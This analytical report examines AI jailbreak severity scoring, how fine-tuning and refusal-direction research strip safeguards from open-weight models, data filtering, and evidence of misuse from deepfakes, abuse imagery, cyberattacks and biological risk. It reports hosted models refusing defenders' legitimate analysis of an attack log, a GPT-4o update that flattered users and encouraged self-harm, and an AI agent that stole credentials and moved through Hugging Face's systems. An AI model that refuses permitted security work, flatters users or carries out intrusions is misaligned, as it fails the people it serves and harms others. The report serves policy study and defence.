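### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but not lower it.

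The last column of this table applies the four measures to Amazon's finding. The estimates are the author's own.

| Measure | What it covers | Author's estimate for Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Zero, because weaker public models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Fairly low, since it worked on several flaws but for one kind of task |
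| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Medium, since the request was simple but manual steps followed |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High, since programmers make similar requests every day |

The result is CJS-0, because a score of zero for capability gain makes the rating zero regardless of the other scores. Someone who agreed with the government would need to dispute only the capability gain score. If the technique could make Fable find flaws that other models can't, that score would be above zero, and the high discoverability would then raise the rating.

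Measuring gain against existing tools makes sense as an estimate of marginal risk, but it makes the rating of a jailbreak in one developer's model depend on competitors' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both cheap to jailbreak. If reviewers count a cheaply jailbroken rival as an existing tool, a Fable jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities will score low. Every developer could then cite the others' weaknesses as a reason not to fix its own.

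In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Ferreira compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate software flaws, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the same comparison for Anthropic's draft. The two proposals may well share an origin, since Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum. But no developer appears to have published ratings of jailbreaks in its own models, and no government appears to have said at what rating it would act.

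Anthropic opened an unpaid HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks around the time of Fable's return. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme's results would be a good test of the scale, but five months later Anthropic does not seem to have published how many reports arrived, how it rated them or what it fixed. Publishing the number of reports at each level would show whether outsiders had found anything worse than Amazon did, without helping attackers.

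### What public access contributed

The case is weak support for the many-eyes argument, because Amazon's researchers could probably have found the same behaviour without Fable's public release. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and an early partner, and according to Moussouris its researchers also tested Mythos, which the public could not use. The case also does not show that closed testing failed, because Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks of this kind.

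The public's contribution is harder to judge. 0DIN reported that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable before the suspension, and it expected its members to find more after the model came back. 0DIN's business depends on such findings, and the count doesn't measure how much help the jailbreaks gave, so all 11 could be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

Further outside review of the evidence might have helped more than further attempts to break the model. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and colleagues who had not read it signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence before the suspension. A neutral laboratory with access to the report could have run the same code through other public models and told both sides whether Fable had done anything unusual.

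### Would such penalties encourage reporting?

The threat of a suspension gives developers a strong reason to take reports seriously. The government source's complaint to Axios implies that Anthropic would have avoided the order with a quick pause, and the company introduced round-the-clock monitoring and an open reporting channel after the shutdown. But a developer that can lose its main product over a minor flaw also has a reason to keep reports quiet, require finders to stay silent or discourage outside testing. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but its competitors may hesitate to make the same promise after seeing what one report led to.

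People who find flaws face mixed incentives too. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable. Researchers who rely on a model may keep quiet about its flaws if a report could take it away. A competitor could gain from reporting a trivial jailbreak to the government, since the model's developer might lose weeks of business.

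So far there is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger. Pliny withheld the details of a new jailbreak in July, a month after publicising one of Fable, but nothing links that decision to the shutdown. Counts of reports to several developers before and after June 2026 would be more informative, but none appear to be public. Much probably depends on what triggers the penalty. Developers have a reason to answer reports quickly if a government acts when they ignore a serious one. But if the existence of a flaw is enough, the developers that allow the most outside scrutiny run the greatest risk.

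## What have open-weight releases revealed, and can it be repaired?

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone within hours and bring it back with a new classifier. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options, but anyone looking for flaws can then study the model far more closely than a hosted one, without asking permission.

### What a copy of the weights makes possible

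A user of a hosted model sees only its answers, but someone with the weights can also watch the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and change them to see how the answers change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research into how models work and how to make them safe needs this access. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so they have an interest in the argument, but there are good examples of such research. Canesse and colleagues could not have tested their repairs on a hosted model, because activation steering changes those internal numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of open models depended on a surprisingly simple feature of their internal activity, which helps explain why refusal training is so fragile. Some attackers have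 used that research to switch refusal off.

A downloaded copy of a model also stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can change the model or its classifiers at any time, and then nobody outside can repeat an earlier test exactly. With a downloaded copy, another laboratory can rerun the test years later, or run it on both the original and the repaired version. But the laboratory cannot repeat the training without the data and code, which most developers withhold.

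Researchers with their own copy of an open-weight model can send it millions of harmful requests, retrain it, or run it without any classifiers, with no risk that a company will close their account. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its biology classifiers only because OpenAI chose to supply a special version. Any competent group could run such a test on an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time.

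Research on open models has also found privacy problems. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes how researchers retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion until it reproduced pictures from its training data. Other researchers extracted near-copies of training pictures from both Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, so the flaw was not limited to downloadable models.

### Abuse images in an open dataset

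The best-documented discovery came from open training data rather than open weights. LAION, a German non-profit, had published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption. Developers disclosed that they had trained Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

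*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, then used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates, which outside organisations verified. They confirmed 1,008 links, about one in every 5.8 million.

Nobody could have found these images from the model's weights alone, because weights do not include a list of the pictures used in training. The open dataset was not enough either, because the search relied on fingerprints held by specialist organisations. LAION's own filters had missed the images. The public had had plenty of time to look, since Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the dataset, came out 16 months before the report. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in public chats. As with Heartbleed,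 open access made the discovery possible, but it also took someone with the right tools and a reason to search.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day it heard about the findings. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of them from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work had begun around September. LAION's complaint is fair, because earlier notice would have let it withdraw the dataset sooner. But cleaning the dataset then took more than eight months, so most of the time went on the repair.

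The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for the whole dataset, so its staff never had to open an illegal image. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the original 1,008, though many of the others had probably stopped working by then.

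LAION also designed the repair for people who already had a copy of the old list. They can compare their copy with the new list and delete any entries the new one lacks. Normally this comparison would reveal the illegal links, just as a public software fix shows attackers which code was faulty. But LAION removed at least 65 million other suspicious entries at the same time, so the deletions don't show which few led to abuse images.

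### What became of the models

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Eight months after Thiel's report, one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People downloaded it there more than 6 million times in one month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

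The model disappeared from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. The article's authors had been asking the companies why it was still there, and thought their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. Runway, which had released the model, called the removal a planned retirement, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The model remained on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

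Later studies suggest that such removals rarely end access to the models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes many older image models, trained on data that was not filtered for abuse material, as still readily available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined explicit-image models that people had shared links to on the message board 4chan. It found that 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded elsewhere.

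The discovery may also have discouraged openness about training data. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions. For a 2024 version, it disclosed only "a wide variety of data", including filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be one reason for the change. If so, researchers like Thiel will have less to examine, although better filtering may also leave less for them to find.

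### Attacks that carry over to hosted models

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that some attacks developed on open models also worked on hosted ones. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still counted this among the risks of publishing weights.

Research on open models gives defenders early warnings. The developer of a hosted model can read about a weakness in another developer's model, check its own model for the same weakness and fix it before anyone attacks. Attackers can also do their trial and error on open models at home, which leaves little for the hosted model's account monitoring to detect.

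How much attackers gain depends on how often attacks that work on one model also work on another. The rewritten forum jailbreaks of 2025 seldom did, while successful attacks in that year's agent contest did more often. An attack that defeats an open model's refusal training must also get past any separate classifiers on a hosted model, which the attacker usually cannot download and study. Companies that run such classifiers and follow the research closely may therefore gain more from open models than they lose, though a company that relies on refusal training alone probably does not.

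### How easily people can remove safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger GPT-OSS model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

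Even a corrected version protects people only while its safeguards stay in place. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to measure how well safeguards survive when someone modifies a model. They tried nine kinds of modification on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened. Some modifications imitated attackers, and others imitated ordinary customers adapting a model for harmless work. For each pairing of model and modification, software tried 40 combinations of settings to find the most damaging one.

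The researchers scored the modified models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack could look successful even if the resulting model complied with every request but had lost most of its knowledge.

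Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special hardening, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 before it was modified, so tampering accounts for only part of its final score.

The researchers then applied seven published defences to three models. Four left the average score under attack within 0.04 of the undefended score on two models. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that the models scored 7% to 9% on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing, but the average score for harmful answers was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

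Defences did better against a much weaker attack. Booster, a defence the researchers tuned, cut the score on one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Such methods might deter someone with little time or skill, but they won't stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder.

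The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the study sound broader than it was. Most of the models tested had no more than 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models. The team also tried a smaller set of attacks on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and found them about as easy to modify. The scores don't show whether a harmful answer would help anyone cause harm.

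The benchmark is an example of outsiders correcting developers' claims. Papers on these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to its weights. When other researchers tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues could check the five hardened models because the developers had published the weights.

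Safeguards can also weaken by accident. In *TamperBench*, retraining on harmless material raised the harmfulness scores too. A company could download a corrected model, adapt it to its own work and weaken the correction without noticing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that organisations could add to adapted models without retraining them. This would suit a hospital or bank that wants the safeguards back, but someone who had removed them on purpose would have no reason to install it.

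### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Hossain and colleagues tested defences that train a model to refuse. Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to find that material and train the model on it.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, more than ten times as many as earlier defences could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

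That is the most promising result so far for open weights, but outsiders should test it as hard as they have tested the refusal defences, whose reported strength often shrank under testing. O'Brien and Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the 2026 survey that recommends the approach. The survey nonetheless describes the approach's limits. The filter removed many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, on GPT-OSS, was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why the results differ.

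Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues found little lasting benefit from filtering aimed at general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests, or at very narrow scientific topics. Filtering is especially awkward for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Larger models may need more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each example and might work out some of what is missing. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool.

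Developers may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Filtering also cannot repair a model that is already public. It helps only with the next release, and only if people use that release instead of the old one.

### Do people switch to the corrected version?

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, three months after the original. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai for explicit images made with each version and found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2.

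Much of that difference comes from people avoiding version 2 altogether, so it overstates the success of filtering. Based on the paper's counts, Civitai had roughly 76,000 non-explicit variants of version 1 and only about 930 of version 2, an eightyfold difference. Users complained that version 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Stability AI then appears to have resumed training on adult images for its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, and explicit images made with SDXL became common on Civitai.

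Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or the community's tastes may have contributed. Even so, the episode shows that a developer has little power over people who can keep the old version. If the corrected model is worse at something they want, even users with no harmful intent may keep using the old one.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people move from a flawed language model to a repaired one. The closest evidence is on how often software projects change their models at all. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about one in seven, and changed ordinary software libraries three times as often.

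These projects also tended to add new models and keep the old ones. Their main stated reason for changing models was to add a feature, whereas library changes were more often responses to problems. A safety fix released in a new model may therefore reach few existing products unless that model also does something better. The figures cover open-source projects, so companies with security staff may act faster.

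The popularity of models changes quickly by comparison. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's list of 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next. The two findings are compatible if new projects pick the latest model while older projects keep the one they started with. A repair would then spread mainly through new projects, and the flaw would remain in old ones.

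Some users may not know that they have anything to repair. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced a language model whose file could let an attacker run code on the computer that loads it. People had used this model in 82 applications on Hugging Face and adapted it into 24 other models. Several of the adapted models triggered their own security warnings, but most had not been scanned, and the original model's warning did not carry over to them.

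### When defenders needed an open model

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with the models the public downloads.

To work out what had happened, staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own computers. The analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

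Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable had returned with a stricter cyber classifier about two weeks earlier, though nothing shows that the classifier caused the refusals. OpenAI said that its models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. So in this case the defender needed an open-weight model even though the attacker did not.

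This is direct evidence that open weights can help defenders, though not in the way the many-eyes argument predicts, because Hugging Face was using GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, not looking for flaws in the model. The evidence is also a single incident, reported by a company whose business is distributing open models. A hosted service that recognised verified security staff might have done the same analysis, but the staff would still have had to send it the stolen credentials and the attacker's data.

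Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it checked and ready before an attack. It wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

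## How much misuse can be traced to broad access?

The public knows that OpenAI's models drove the July attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI said so. If the agent had run on a downloaded model, perhaps nobody could have identified the model. This difference in traceability distorts most of the evidence about misuse.

When developers of hosted models catch someone misusing them, they decide whether to publish the case and how much detail to give. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it on their own computers. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could pass on some information, but anyone planning a crime can avoid them.

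Counting published cases overstates hosted models' share of misuse. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. If developers publish ten of the hosted cases and investigators trace one of the downloaded cases to its model, the published ratio is ten to one even though the true ratio is one to one.

Records of misuse are also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hide AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, and that most evidence about fake content comes from incident databases, not systematic surveys. Even a well-documented case may not count against broad access. That depends on whether the offender used a hosted or an open-weight model, needed a jailbreak that somebody else had shared, and would have done the same harm without the model or the jailbreak.

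### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step test of whether open models increase a particular harm compared with closed models or older technology. The table shows the test applied to sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. The answers come mostly from the paper's own analysis.

| Step | Question | Answer for sexual deepfakes |
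|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping software, and a single Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media companies can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms |
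| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | People can adapt a model to depict one person, and non-experts can then use it without meeting a developer's filters |
| 5. New defences | How easily can society respond? | Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but websites can remove versions built for abuse |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Models already released will stay in use, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms |

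In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. They thought the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with open models. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro has since proved accurate at finding flaws, so the analysis needs repeating. The paper's sixth step allows for this by listing the assumption that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

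Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it. The test does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Adoption has also been slow. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools.

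The result of a comparison also depends heavily on what the developer chooses to compare. Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI compared it with three open-weight rivals and a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse harmful requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger GPT-OSS model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

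By that comparison, GPT-OSS gives attackers nothing new. But the comparison used an unrestricted o3, which the public could not access, to represent the most an attacker might get out of the ordinary version. If o3's safeguards work well, most attackers get much less from it, and GPT-OSS is a real gain for them. The comparison with open rivals may instead underestimate what was already available, because the researchers did not retrain the rivals to be harmful, as an attacker could.

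### Small increases that add up

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that comparing each model with its predecessors is a "slippery slope". Because nobody can recall open weights, every release permanently raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one. If each release added a hypothetical 5% to the existing risk, no single increase would look alarming, but the total would more than double after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

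Developers could reveal this growth by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022. But that comparison doesn't show whether withholding one model would protect anyone, since attackers may be able to download an equivalent. The marginal test suits a developer deciding about one release, while the fixed comparison suits a government or an industry setting a rule for all releases. For a similar reason, Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore what their rivals were about to publish.

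Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive checks for releases that surpass them and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving, so a release that qualifies for light checks today may be more capable than any model the public could use two years ago.

### Deepfake models on public websites

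The most complete count of tools for misuse concerns images. Anyone can adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person by training a small add-on file, which can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads were still accelerating when the count ended, with almost 2,400 new variants in December 2024.

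The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 depicted real people, 96% of them women. Most subjects of the popular variants were actors, musicians and other well-known people, but the subject of one "Celebrity" variant had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Nobody knows how many of these variants produced sexual images. Only 0.2% of those in the "Celebrity" count had the tag "nude", while 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to choose vague tags. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and they could not count the images other people made at home, which might range from none to thousands per download.

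The uploads show a few people supplying many others. All the celebrity variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975. The average variant had about 430 downloads. This pattern fits Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, because many of the people who download a finished variant could not have made one or would not have bothered.

The release of Flux is the best evidence that a new open model can increase misuse even when a similar one is already public. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Black Forest Labs published Flux's weights in August 2024, yet uploads of model variants depicting celebrities jumped that month. By December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Some uploaders would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion, and Civitai may have been growing for other reasons, so not all of the increase is extra harm.

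In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people, according to an amendment to the Oxford Internet Institute's *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). It could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

People who use these variants need no jailbreak, because the model has no filter. Some would have made deepfakes with older software such as Photoshop, but that takes far more skill than using a finished variant. The share of all sexual deepfakes that comes from open models is harder to estimate. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a fake nude. The pupils download no weights, but the app's operator may well run an open model. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had made intimate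 images of them without consent. Most victims cannot tell which model the person used.

### Why most downloads are not misuse

Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, deepfake variants accounted for only 8.5% of downloads on Civitai and 0.05% on Hugging Face. An open model's total number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of harm.

People rarely label adapted language models this clearly, so researchers have to learn why people want them by asking or observing them. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. The researchers collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed.

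Members wanted to keep their data private, to experiment, and to rely on a model that no company could change or withdraw, which are ordinary reasons that a business or a hospital might share. The difficult software and the better performance of closed models put many of them off. Some members also wanted to escape refusals that they saw as censorship. That motive is ambiguous, because a novelist annoyed by false refusals and a fraudster looking for help could describe it in the same words.

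The study gives no figures for how common each motive is, and people planning crimes are unlikely to disclose their plans on Reddit. It does show that people have many lawful reasons to download a model, including one without refusals. Hugging Face's own staff had such a reason when hosted models would not analyse the attack on their systems.

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). The total was 14% higher than in 2024, while the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440. The videos often depicted recognisable real children, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), which also reports these increases.

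The increase then sped up. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, or almost three times as many per month (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). AI material was still a relatively small part of what people reported to the IWF in 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found, so some of the growth could come from more searching. They also don't show which software was used. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November update to the first *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making this material. This harm has the most direct link to open weights of any in this section.

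Offenders traded abuse images long before these models existed, and some would have continued without them. Open models let offenders make unlimited new images of a specific child, with no developer monitoring what they do. Kapoor and colleagues warned that the volume might overwhelm the police, who cannot easily tell which images show a child in immediate danger.

In the first half of 2026, a British helpline for under-18s also received 420 reports from children of sexual images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Ordinary editing software may have produced some of these images, so the figure is weaker evidence about AI than the IWF's own assessments.

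### Fraud and cyberattacks

Most published cases of cybercrime involve hosted models, as expected, since the developers of those models do most of the reporting. Bengio and colleagues drew on threat reports, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. One attacker relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Google found malware that used an AI model to change its own behaviour while running. In November 2025 a developer reported that its models had done 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion, and that people had stepped in only for critical decisions.

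These attackers mostly did familiar things faster or on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues thought that AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They judged its contribution to data theft to be limited and probably less important than other causes, even though ten large ransomware groups had increased the volume of data they stole by 93%. They added that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. Those attackers matter most to the argument about access, but nobody has counted them.

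Later evidence is mixed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of AI systems carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later, but one of the models behind it was not yet public, so broad access cannot fully explain it. Lbath and colleagues also did not find that attackers had become quicker to exploit new software flaws.

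Attackers have good reason to switch to open-weight models. Malware that calls a hosted model stops working when the provider suspends the account, but no provider can cut off a capable open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. The number of attackers who have switched is unknown, and threat reports from developers of hosted models would not reveal it.

The role of shared jailbreaks is just as unclear. Bengio and colleagues do not connect any of these attacks to a jailbreak from a public forum. Jailbreaks posted in 2023 could work for five months or more, so criminals had time to use them. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools, some with jailbreak prompts built in, so a buyer can use a jailbreak without seeing it. Other attackers may need only an ordinary defensive request, like the one that worked for Amazon's researchers.

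Impersonation fraud is better documented but harder to trace to a particular tool. Criminals have used cloned voices and fake video to persuade company executives to transfer millions, and in one study people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Many tools for making these fakes are free or cheap and need no expertise, so easy access probably matters. But a recording rarely shows whether the software was hosted or downloaded, and criminals impersonated relatives and employers by phone long before they could clone voices.

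### The flood of fake news that OpenAI feared

In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news. That fear has been tested more fairly than most predictions, because much better text generators have since become available to everyone, both as hosted services and as open models.

Governments and other groups have tried to use AI models for influence campaigns. OpenAI, for example, caught accounts using its models to write material for a covert campaign. But when developers investigated such campaigns, they found little evidence that people shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that getting people to see a message often costs more than writing it, in which case a tool that makes writing cheaper reduces only the smaller cost.

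The 1% figure depends on how well platforms recognise AI text, and it predates the latest video generators. In experiments, AI systems persuade people at least as well as non-experts do, so the danger is real. The evidence so far is against a large effect but does not rule out one in the future.

### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues describe no biological attack in which AI played a part, so the evidence comes from tests. The most informative are uplift studies, which compare a group that works with an AI model to one that has only the internet. The uplift is the difference between their results. For legal and safety reasons, researchers usually give participants harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon.

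Early uplift studies found little or no effect, and most of their results were statistically insignificant. But they used weaker models and few participants, so they are poor evidence that current models are harmless. A later study by Anthropic, published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. In another test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for another study with novices, but had not reported the results when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

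An uplift study of a model without safeguards measures how much the model could help an attacker, but an attacker using a hosted model must also get past its safeguards. A shared universal jailbreak could remove most of that work, so publishing one would be more dangerous in this field than in any other. Safeguards are a much smaller obstacle in open-weight models, the best of which trail closed models by less than a year. People can therefore probably now download models about as capable as those Anthropic tested in 2025, unless developers removed the dangerous material from the training data.

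Specialised biology software is often open already. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. In another survey, only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Much of this software is useful mainly to people with scientific training, but general-purpose models are making it easier for others to use.

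None of this shows how many more people could make a weapon. An attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the skill to do difficult laboratory work, and some experts think these are bigger obstacles than a lack of information. People also disagree about whether AI would mainly help novices or make existing experts faster. Better tests may not answer these questions soon. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that existing methods might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger.

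### What the evidence supports for each harm

The last column of this table is a judgement about whether broad access has spread the harm, not about how serious the harm is.

| Harm | Hosted or open-weight tool | Shared jailbreak needed? | Would it have happened anyway? | Has broad access spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Often open-weight | No, with open models | Some of it, but with more effort and fewer images | Documented |
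| Cyberattacks | Mostly hosted in published cases; open-weight use is largely unseen | Unknown, and often unnecessary | Much of it, though some attackers relied on AI | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Fraud by impersonation | Rarely identified | Unknown | Some of it, less convincingly | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Biological weapons | Tests of both kinds | Probably, for the best-protected hosted models | No known case to judge | Plausible but unmeasured |
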